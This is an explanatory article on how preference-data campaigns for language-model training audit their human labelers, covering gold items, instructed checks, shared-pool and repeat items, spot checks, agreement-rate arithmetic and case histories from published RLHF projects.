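# Auditing preference labelers during a campaign: hidden gold items, spot checks and drift detection

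## What do ongoing audits of preference labelers check, and why are they needed?

Companies that build language models pay people to compare the models' answers and say which is better, then train the models on those judgments. A campaign to collect them can last months. Ongoing audits check whether people still read what they judge and still apply the company's standards. During the campaign, the company hides test items among the ordinary ones, gets second opinions from researchers, keeps a running score for each person, and retrains or dismisses those whose score falls too low. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models, and that some lost the work for having an AI tool do it.

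A person who judges model responses for pay is a labeler. Papers also write annotator, rater or worker for the same job.

### From one comparison to a trained model

In a preference comparison, a labeler sees a prompt (a user's request to the model) with two or more responses and says which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a comparison whose prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other leaves the choice to personal preference in 53. Many campaigns also ask how strongly the labeler prefers the chosen response. Labelers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, used a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and were asked to justify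 their choice in a sentence or two.

A preference label only compares two responses. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even when both are wrong, a model can still learn from a sound judgment of which is less wrong.

Thousands of these labels train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had a team of about 40 labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Training pushes the number for the preferred response in each pair above the number for the other, and the gap between the two numbers, r(A) and r(B), translates into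 a probability:

P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one means about 73%, and a gap of two means about 88%. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score high. Labelers don't see most of these responses. If tired labelers start picking the longer response, the reward model will learn to score longer responses higher, and the language model will learn to write them.

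### Why an entry test is not enough

Campaigns commonly test applicants before hiring them. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often applicants agreed with researchers when ranking responses and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Such a test measures a person once, on one set of responses and against one version of the guidelines, but the person's labeling, the responses and the guidelines all change over months.

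One reason to keep auditing labelers is that they tire. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three labelers who marked the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh, and agreement among the labelers fell most steeply in the batches with many long runs. The study had only three labelers, and the trend was weak for one of them. Labeling can also get worse within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined the work of people who had each labeled 200 pictures in sequence, and found one who was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Two others changed more gradually and still passed the session's attention checks. The researchers chose these three because their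 accuracy changed, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is.

Labelers also take shortcuts, answering by a simple rule, at random or with an AI tool instead of judging the responses. They don't necessarily do this in bad faith. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels, and they expect unmonitored labelers to start guessing to save effort.

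Drift is a lasting change in the standards or accuracy of one labeler or of the whole group. Standards can change even when labelers try as hard as before. A labeler who has read several thousand polished responses may have become harder to please, and if everyone on the project has read the same ones, the whole group may shift together without any one labeler standing out from the rest.

The material that labelers judge also changes during a campaign. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with responses coming from the model in training or a closely related one. If the data improves the model, a labeler who was choosing between a good and a bad response in the first week may be choosing between two good ones in the last. Guidelines change too. The instructions for InstructGPT "evolved over the course of the project", and labelers put helpfulness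 first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who kept using the old order in those evaluations would have given wrong answers even while paying full attention.

### Five instruments

Auditors have five main checks at their disposal, and these differ in what they set beside the labeler's answer.

A gold item is a comparison with an answer fixed in advance, mixed unmarked into ordinary work to check the labeler against the campaign's own answer key. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that the answer should be nearly certain and that the item should look like the rest of the work, so that people treat both alike. In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), five of each labeler's 50 tasks were gold items,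 and the researchers removed anyone who failed them. Because the answers are nearly certain, a labeler who looks just long enough to notice an obviously broken response, and guesses whenever the call is close, will pass. The easier the items, the less they distinguish between labelers. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which collected choices between two answers about long videos, used trivial questions for 10% of the items, with a rule to discard all ratings from anyone who failed, and reports 40 passes out of 40.

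An instructed check tells the labeler which answer to give ("Please select the first option"), so it tests only whether the labeler is reading. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on hate speech in TikTok comments, used about ten such checks per 100 items in its entry test, five in the pilot and three in the main round. One candidate passed them but barely agreed with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The candidate's average κ was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Instructed checks are also easy to recognize. In an experiment with 90 labelers, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared people who got every check right with people who missed at least one. The gap in the quality of their ordinary work was larger when the checks were gold items than when they were instructed checks.

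A shared-pool item is an ordinary comparison given to many labelers so that an auditor can compare each of them with the rest. It needs no answer key, which makes it useful for auditing preferences. But a labeler who disagrees with the others may be careless or may hold an honest minority view, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. *PhyGround* (2026), in which people scored generated videos, therefore removed labelers whose scores were far from the others' only if they also showed another warning sign, such as giving identical scores on every dimension of a video. A shared pool also can't reveal a mistake that everybody makes.

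A repeat item has the same labeler judge the same comparison twice, with their first answer as the reference. This allows for any taste, as long as it is stable. Perfect stability is too much to expect. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled passages of text, and one kept the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). Repeats don't catch consistent errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Such a labeler, or one who always picks the longer response, can be very consistent while measuring something the campaign did not ask about.

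In a spot check, a researcher or senior reviewer judges a sample of a labeler's finished work. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), reviewers inspected a random 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of that sample was wrong, a different labeler redid the batch. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), five data engineers and the researchers checked the work of 22 labelers, and the team refined its rules along the way. Of the five instruments, spot checks are the most likely to uncover a misunderstanding of the guidelines, because someone examines the work itself. They are expensive, and on questions of taste they measure how closely the labeler agrees with the reviewer, whose own judgment then needs checking.

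A falling score on gold items, in the shared pool or at a spot check can come from harder responses as easily as from a worse labeler. To separate the two, a campaign needs to hold something constant, such as an anchor comparison. This is a fixed kind of comparison that every batch includes, for instance an old model's response against one that a person wrote. Suppose labelers preferred the human text 70% of the time in March and 55% in May. Because the material is of the same kind, any change beyond sampling noise comes from the labelers.

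### The agreement rate, and one labeler's week

Most audits summarize their findings as an agreement rate, which is the share of items on which a labeler gives the same answer as a reference. The reference can be a gold answer, a researcher's answer or the answers of other labelers. The rate has to be compared with the agreement expected from random picks, which is 50% when choosing between two responses and 25% when choosing the best of four. With a six-step scale of preference strength, chance agreement is still about 50% if the auditor counts only which response the labeler preferred.

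Liu, Wang and colleagues give a simple model that turns the rate into something more telling. A labeler judges some share of the items with attention and flips a coin on the remainder. That share is the care rate, written η. If every attentive judgment matches the reference, then on pairs

agreement rate = η + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + η)/2

and an agreement rate of 75% means η = 0.5. With four options the formula becomes η + (1 − η)/4, and the same 75% means η of about 0.67.

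Take an invented labeler, Ana, who judges 400 comparisons of two responses in a forty-hour week, or one every six minutes. Twenty of the 400 are gold items, four a day, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them. That is 5% of her work, half the share in the virtual try-on study. On Friday the software counts 15 matches with the answer key, an agreement rate of 75%. This campaign has set its pass mark at 16 of 20, or 80%. Ana has missed it by one. The manager sends her to a retraining session and holds back her 380 ordinary labels until someone has looked at them. (Spot checks at the 20% share in *MultiWorldBench* would have meant 80 comparisons, and a reviewer working at Ana's pace would have spent eight hours on her alone.)

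The formula assumes that an attentive labeler always matches the key. On that assumption, Ana's 15 matches out of 20 put her care rate at 0.5, which would make about 190 of her 380 ordinary labels coin flips. But if some items are less clear than the key's writer believed, attentive people might choose the gold answer only four times in five. A labeler who gives every item her full attention should then expect 16 matches, so 15 would be unremarkable. In that case, Ana's failure is a false flag, an audit failure by a labeler who is working properly. Repeated over many labelers, false flags could produce narrowing, a loss of honest variety in the labels that the audit itself causes.

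### Preferences without a right answer

Every instrument except the repeat item measures the labeler against an outside standard, but many comparisons have no such standard. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each comparison. Labelers disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other, and more than three quarters of these disagreements concerned matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. The necklace question is such a case, since a labeler who wants a short answer and one who wants the list of factors have both read the responses properly. As Ghafouri and colleagues stress, a labeler may also have no preference at all, for example between two routine greetings, but must still choose one.

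The care-rate model shows what this does to an audit. Let p be the probability that an attentive labeler gives the reference answer. The agreement rate on pairs is then

½ + η(p − ½)

When a gold item is clear, p is close to 1, and the expected rate rises from 50% towards 100% as care increases. When a comparison divides attentive people evenly, p is ½, so the second term is zero and the expected rate is 50% for every value of η. Ana's expected score on the necklace comparison would therefore be the same whether she spent her six minutes weighing the two answers or tossed a coin.

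## How have preference-collection campaigns audited their labelers?

Two of the most detailed public accounts of labeler audits come from OpenAI projects in 2019 and 2020 that trained models to summarize text. In the 2019 project, a labeling company ran the audits, and its labelers often disagreed with the researchers. In the 2020 project, the researchers took over the audits and got much closer agreement. Later teams borrowed from both projects, and one found that gold items were poorly suited to its work.

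### 2019: a labeling company runs the audit

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) taught language models to continue a story in a chosen style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a labeler picked the best of four responses. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, provided the labelers and handled quality control. The researchers supplied written instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

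Scale first taught the task to a small number of trusted labelers, who labeled a large set of comparisons. When several of them chose the same response, that comparison became a gold item. Scale mixed these gold items into its freelancers' work. Software tracked how well each freelancer did on them and adjusted the chance that the next item would be gold, based partly on Scale's confidence that the freelancer could label that category correctly. Presumably newcomers saw many gold items and proven labelers few. Freelancers who did badly on them were taken off the task. Scale also occasionally checked quality against a few answers from the researchers.

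The gold items became easier to spot as the project went on. Their responses all came from the original model, as did those in the ordinary comparisons at first, but the model's responses looked different after training. Labels also went into the reward model almost at once, so it might already have learned from a poor labeler's work by the time Scale identified that labeler. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

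The audit also used up paid work. The researchers did not train on answers to quality-control questions, and Scale threw away the labels of people it rejected. Ziegler and colleagues warn that in a short project, this overhead can easily exceed the number of labels the researchers use.

An earlier version of the task, which asked for ratings from 1 to 10, was harder still to audit. Two good labelers could use the scale differently, and if most scores clustered at 7 and 8, someone could fool the filter by a simple strategy such as always entering 7. (The scores also drifted as the model's responses changed.)

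To measure agreement, Scale gave 5% of all comparisons to five different labelers each. The rest got one answer each, so this 5% accounted for about 21% of all answers. After collection ended, the researchers sampled 100 of these comparisons, and two researchers answered each one.

| Who agrees with whom | Sentiment of a story | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |
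| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. Those are the appendix's figures for pairs of labelers, so the main text probably took them from the wrong row.)

Even the researchers, who knew what they wanted, chose the same response only about six times in ten. On summaries, they agreed with each other 36 points more often than chance, but with the labelers only 13 points more often. The labelers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, which could mean they shared a habit that the researchers did not. The margins of error on those last two rates are two and five points, so the difference could be chance, but the researchers did find such a habit. Labelers strongly preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original,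 probably because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues blame the fast turnaround for their failure to catch this. The gold items may also have contributed, because their answers came from trusted labelers, who may have had the same habit.

### 2020: the researchers take over

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with much of the same team. They now sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the labels before training on them. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and built their own labeling website. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

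The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers before writing the instructions. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

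In the main phase, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, because ambiguities in a summary are harder to notice once you know the story. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded both their choice and their confidence. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool. The researchers regarded the agreement rates on these shared items as "crude measures of quality", and also showed labelers their disagreements with others to help them improve.

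The researchers occasionally did the comparisons too, and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. They used this to set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which the labeler's answers would match theirs 80% of the time on average. A mild preference might therefore pass from one labeler but not from another, whose answers might count only near the ends of the scale. The researchers used the thresholds to keep only the more confident labels in the data with which they chose between reward models, not to decide which labelers kept the job.

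The team did much of its auditing through conversation. Labelers could raise difficult comparisons in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some discussed disagreements with a researcher on video calls. The team kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest, though excluding labels from people with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Most batches also included anchor comparisons to guard against drift.

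The main agreement figures come from comparisons between two summaries by the same small model, for which the team had the most answers from researchers. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Both figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably raises them. Across all comparisons, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the disagreement among researchers must therefore have come from one of them missing something or weighing it differently, though people also tend to converge when they discuss a question.

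The 2019 labelers chose between four responses and the 2020 labelers between two, so the raw percentages don't compare directly. A rough correction divides the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the Reddit summaries of 2019, this gives 17% between researchers and labelers and 48% between researchers. The figures for 2020 are 54% and 46%, respectively. Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while labelers' agreement with researchers rose from far below that level to at least matching it. The improvement was large even allowing for the different models and the omitted ties. But the team changed the schedule, the training, the feedback and the contact with labelers all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the audits.

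### 2022: three laboratory projects

For InstructGPT, OpenAI put its most visible effort into choosing labelers. Besides taking the agreement tests, applicants wrote answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. During the work, the researchers gave labelers feedback and answered their questions in a chat room. In their account of the data collection, Ouyang and colleagues describe no gold items or spot checks after screening. They report that the labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose labels were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may have had other benefits, such as alertness to harmful text, but the screened labelers did not agree with each other more than the unscreened ones did.

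*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), another OpenAI project, describes occasional checks during collection. Labelers wrote, ranked and critiqued answers. The team looked at how often other labelers found fault with a person's written answers and how often labelers agreed on rankings. To measure agreement, it generally shared 5% of tasks between ten labelers. If that means 5% of distinct tasks were judged ten times each and the rest once, about a third of all judgments (50 of every 145) were on shared tasks.

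In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic considered the usual combination of gold items and shared-pool items but found it hard to adapt. Their labelers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the better response at each turn. Every conversation was different, and how hard each choice was depended on the topic, the labeler's own writing and the model, which the team kept updating.

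The researchers tried having labelers review each other's conversations, but agreement between labeler and reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so labelers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. The researchers also considered judging labelers by their performance as reviewers, but these scores matched poorly with the researchers' own spot checks of the conversations. A campaign that dismissed people based on either score could have lost some of its best labelers.

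Bai and colleagues conclude that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls. This is some evidence that a campaign can do without them, but the circumstances were favorable because most of the comparisons that mattered came from about 30 selected labelers who were in daily contact with the researchers. The team also had no audited group to compare them with.

### 2023 and 2024: feedback, spot checks and heavy filtering

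Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes four entry tests. In one, applicants graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, says it is unclear whether the tests applied to preference labelers or only to people who wrote example answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says more about checks on finished work, describing quality analysis and human evaluation of the preference data. Meta used the findings to refine its prompts and to give labelers "systematic, actionable feedback".

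Spot checks can also expose a fault in the guidelines. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of preferences about the safety of answers, a contractor supplied 70 full-time labelers. The researchers' agreement with the contractor required them to sample at least 10% of the data. Researchers and labelers turned out to have different ideas of what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question, because the criteria were too simple. After the team changed its approach, agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%. The researchers did not require full agreement because they thought it unrealistic and not commercially viable for the contractor.

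Nvidia's datasets combined review with heavy filtering. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 labelers from Scale scored single responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each response, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it. Every label then went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. Scale removed the labels of people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. In total, Scale and the researchers excluded about half of all the labels collected.

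Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and introduced the checks, and ended at 0.791. Part of that rise comes from the method itself, since the team kept only the three scores that agreed best. Suppose the first three labelers give a response 0, 2 and 4, and the two extra labelers give it 1 and 3. Keeping three neighboring scores, such as 1, 2 and 3, cuts the spread from four points to two even if nobody judged more carefully. The response then also passes the final filter, which removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences may reflect individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

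### 2025 and 2026: larger campaigns and written reasons

By 2025 the scale had grown. More than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Scale and the translation company Translated managed separate groups. Wang and colleagues say that quality control filtered out labelers who underperformed, and that the rules forbade AI tools but encouraged web searches. Their description of how they built the dataset contains no audit rate and no pass mark. It does contain a hint that the companies' own management affects the labels. Scale's labelers often called one response clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better", and the researchers suspect that Scale may have trained its people, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. (The prompts also differed, which could explain it equally well.)

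*Aegis2.0* (2025) describes the weekly routine in much more detail, although its labelers sorted text into safety categories rather than comparing responses. Two or three times a week, project leads rechecked 15 randomly chosen items, and often 20 or 30, out of every 100 that three labelers had completed. They sent each labeler the corrections with a short explanation based on the guidelines. Between batches, labelers had at least one full eight-hour day to review their own work and were told not to look at anyone else's. This arrangement takes a lot of labor and relies mainly on labelers to correct their own errors.

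Other campaigns gave similar feedback remotely and in multiple languages. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, compared outside companies' labels with gold labels from its own experts, looked for systematic misreadings, and held weekly sessions with the companies' labelers. Labelers of a Polish preference dataset for *PLLuM* (2025) received individual reports and discussed errors and edge cases in group debriefings.

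*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which the researchers wanted people in five countries to choose by their own opinions and values. Because disagreement with a researcher or other labelers was not evidence of poor labeling, they instead checked whether people paid attention and could explain their choices.

Every labeler first completed ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Attention tests made up 9.4% of these tasks. They were very easy gold items in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might offer a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Labelers who failed two tests were removed. (With ten tasks each, 9.4% is about one test per person, so few labelers could have failed two unless the share counts single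 turns or some people received extra tests.) Labelers were also assessed in groups of 500 from one country and language. A group could move on to the main work only after it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors rated at least 85% of its written explanations as medium or high quality.

In the main phase, the researchers required written reasons for 28% of the choices and audited them in a similar way. They removed people who gave poor explanations at least twice, who pasted the same text repeatedly, or whom they suspected of using AI to write. Over the whole project they removed more than 350 labelers, while about 3,600 took part. The method lets an unusual preference pass as long as the labeler can defend it, but it also tests how well people write. Even labelers in Brazil, France and Italy who judged responses in their own languages had to write their explanations in English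 so that the auditors could read them, which put people with sound preferences but weak English at a disadvantage.

The table below also includes two 2026 projects described earlier, the virtual try-on study and *MultiWorldBench*. Some of the table's audit rates are shares of each labeler's items, while others are shares of distinct comparisons or of finished labels, so the same rate can mean very different amounts of audited work.

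| Campaign | Instrument | Rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Gold items | Varied with confidence in the labeler | Removal of those who failed |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Shared-pool items, researcher comparisons | 10–20% of each labeler's items; researchers occasionally | Feedback; dismissal of the weakest |
| *BeaverTails* | Spot checks | At least 10% of the data | Changed criteria |
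| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2* | Human review, agreement with others | At least two reviews per label | Removal of labels from "untrusted" people |
| *Aegis2.0* | Spot checks | At least 15% of items | Corrections with explanations |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, main phase | Written reasons | 28% of choices | Removal after repeated poor reasons |
| Virtual try-on study | Gold items | 10% of tasks | Removal of those who failed |
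| *MultiWorldBench* | Spot checks | 20% of each batch | New labeler redoes the batch if over 10% of the sample is wrong |

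## Which comparisons can serve as gold items when preferences have no right answer?

A comparison can serve as a gold item if almost everyone who reads it properly picks the same response. Many comparisons fail this test. Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions includes an example from HelpSteer, a predecessor of *HelpSteer2*. The prompt asks for the history of the bed, and both responses go from simple platforms through canopies to adjustable beds. As with the necklace question, either choice is reasonable, so neither can be the gold answer.

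Better candidates for gold items include comparisons that researchers have answered or on which trusted labelers agree. The people running a campaign can also damage one response in a pair on purpose, or look for pairs in which a reward model scores one response far above the other.

### Answers from researchers and trusted labelers

The simplest answer key is one researcher's opinion, but that isn't reliable enough. Researchers in OpenAI's 2020 project agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, a researcher taking a 20-item test written by a colleague would match 14 or 15 answers on average, and would probably fall short of the 16 Ana needed to pass. A key that researchers have discussed is much safer, since discussion raised their agreement to about 95%. But labelers don't hear the discussion, so an answer that researchers had to argue over may not be obvious to them.

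Scale AI's gold items for the 2019 project came from agreement among trusted labelers. Requiring agreement removes many disputed comparisons, but some get through by luck, since three people choosing at random between two responses will all agree a quarter of the time. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 pairs. On 600 of them, 95% of attentive people prefer the same response, and the other 400 divide people evenly. If the company keeps every pair on which three trusted labelers agree, it will keep about 515 clear pairs and 100 divided ones, so about a sixth of its gold items will have no right answer. With five trusted labelers, it will keep about 464 clear pairs and 25 divided ones, and the share falls to about a twentieth. Scale's labelers chose among four responses, which makes agreement by luck rarer. Adding more labelers won't remove a habit they all share, such as the 2019 labelers'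 liking for copied sentences.

### Damaged responses

A comparison can serve as a gold item if someone has spoiled one of the responses on purpose, because the right answer is then known without a vote. The damage can be crude. *DARC* (2026), which studied how to choose among a model's responses when people disagree about them, included pairs with one irrelevant or nonsensical response in its human evaluation. About 10% of all items were checks, split between attention checks of this sort and other gold items. The researchers excluded labelers who repeatedly failed, and gave as example limits more than two missed attention checks or more than 20% of gold answers out of range.

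Such checks are easy to pass. In *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), a study of watermarks for text collections, each labeler's batch contained an off-topic answer, a pair of identical sentences and a pair of unrelated ones. All five labelers passed all three checks. Yet when two labelers rated the quality of the same ordinary answers, their agreement was about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement may have come from differences in taste, but the checks could not be used to separate taste from carelessness.

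Translation researchers have tried subtler damage. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for running translation evaluations, lets a campaign require that labelers score a translation higher than an intentionally bad version. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) added an error to existing translations and compared the scores of the two versions. Labelers scored the original higher in 86% of cases under one scoring method and 78% under another. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) included 12 checks in every 100 segments, and each check had one damaged stretch of text. Labelers passed about 65% of these checks without AI help and about 69% when an AI tool marked likely errors but deliberately skipped the planted ones.

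These labelers scored each translation separately. Showing the original and the damaged copy side by side would make the error easier to find, but two nearly identical responses would stand out from the rest of the work. Pairing the damaged copy with a different response would hide the check better, but some labelers might then prefer the damaged copy for good reasons, such as a clearer explanation, so the answer would no longer be certain.

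A campaign can also avoid the problem by asking a factual question about the responses. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), 12 students and researchers compared chatbot responses that contained advertisements. They gave their preferences and also had to say which response placed the advertisement earlier and supply its text. Software compared that text with the real sentence. The researchers replaced any record that failed either check. Nobody could fail for having an unusual preference, but a labeler could find both advertisements, pass the checks, and still guess which response was better.

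### Pairs with a wide gap in reward

Liu and colleagues propose to automate the search with a reward model. For each unlabeled pair s, with responses y₁ and y₂, they calculate

c(s) = |P(y₁ preferred) − ½|

where P is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer y₁. A gap of zero between the two rewards gives c = 0, a gap of one gives 0.23, a gap of two gives 0.38, and very wide gaps approach the maximum of 0.5. The method ranks all pairs by c and takes as many as the campaign needs from the top.

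Gold items should have nearly certain answers and resemble ordinary items in both format and distribution. The researchers draw these two criteria from a model of how labelers respond to bonuses. Without certain answers, a labeler's pay would depend on luck or taste. The two criteria conflict to some extent. Gold from the campaign's own pool will have the right format, but the pairs with the widest gaps in quality aren't typical of the pool. If most pairs contain two good responses, a pair with one terrible response will stand out.

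To test the method, Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the predictions matched more than 90% of the preferences among the tenth of pairs with the highest c. Agreement was lower when they included less certain pairs. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

The recorded preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings rather than human choices. From PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and treated the safe one as preferred. Even with a 90% match, a careful labeler will miss about two of every 20 gold items if the recorded preference is what that labeler would choose. Liu and colleagues suggest using the reward model to find candidates and having human experts remove the doubtful ones.

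The experts should also look for patterns among the candidates. If the reward model scores long responses too highly, the longer response will win in many of the pairs with the highest c, and a labeler who always picks the longer response will do well on them.

### The experiment with 90 labelers

Liu and colleagues compared gold items with instructed checks using 90 labelers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each labeler chose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Liu and colleagues mentioned the bonus in the instructions and told labelers that the check looked similar to the other questions.

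For 45 of the labelers, the checks were two gold pairs chosen by the c method. A reward model trained on the same dataset gave the preferred response in each pair a probability above 0.9999, which requires a reward gap of more than nine. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The researchers picked that response at random, so it could be the unsafe one. In their published example, the sentence directs labelers to a response that explains how to humiliate an ex on social media. A labeler who overlooked the sentence and judged that pair on its merits would have failed the check.

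The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of check | Labelers who passed both checks | Labelers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

On seven pairs, the gaps amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a pair per person. The case for gold items over instructed checks depends on the difference between the gaps, which is about four points and could easily be due to chance. If the answers are independent, that difference has a standard error of at least five points, however many labelers passed or failed.

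Liu and colleagues also suggest that gold items have more influence on how labelers behave, but the gaps can't establish this because the labelers' own answers determined which column they were in. The first row shows only that people who do well on two clear safety comparisons tend to do well on seven others. Testing whether gold items make people more careful would require comparing the average accuracy of everyone who received them with that of everyone who received instructed checks.

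Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's existing labels. The researchers used only pairs for which a reward model gave the labeled choice a probability above 0.9, so the seven ordinary pairs were nearly gold items themselves. Some were still arguable. For example, one prompt is a request for ways to shame a political opponent during a debate, and both responses give advice on doing so, so a careful labeler could easily have chosen the "wrong" one. It is still unknown whether gold items also predict how well people judge close comparisons, which matter a great deal in preference campaigns.

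### Easy gold and hard gold

Easy gold items catch only gross neglect, and hard ones can penalize labelers for honest disagreement. Suppose Ana reads everything, while her colleague Ben guesses unless one response is obviously broken. On 20 easy items, both will score close to 20. On 20 items where attentive people choose the gold answer four times in five, Ana can expect to score 16 and Ben 10. The harder items distinguish Ana from Ben, but they also put Ana's expected score right at the pass mark.

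Suppose that Ana likes short answers more than most people do, and that five of the 20 gold answers favor a longer response for its extra detail. She will miss those five and can expect to get 12 of the other 15 right. That total is closer to Ben's expected score than to the pass mark, even though she has read every word. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't help her, because she would keep missing the same kind of item. If the campaign dismisses her, it also loses her preference for short answers.

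But an item can be hard without being a matter of taste. A false date in a well-written answer takes effort to find, but few labelers will defend it once they have found it. The same goes for a response that exceeds a word limit in the prompt. Damaged responses are the best source of such items, because whoever plants the error can choose how visible it is. The organizers should try the items on people they know to be careful before setting a pass mark. The translation studies suggest that even these people will miss some of the errors.

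### Written rules and personal opinions

Whether a disputed comparison can be a gold item also depends on what labelers were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive tasks, in which labelers apply a written rule, from descriptive tasks, in which they give their own view. They argue that a project should choose one, because otherwise its data will neither capture the range of people's beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

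To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 labelers into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered this second question too, but received only a short definition.

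| Instructions | Average agreement between two labelers | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

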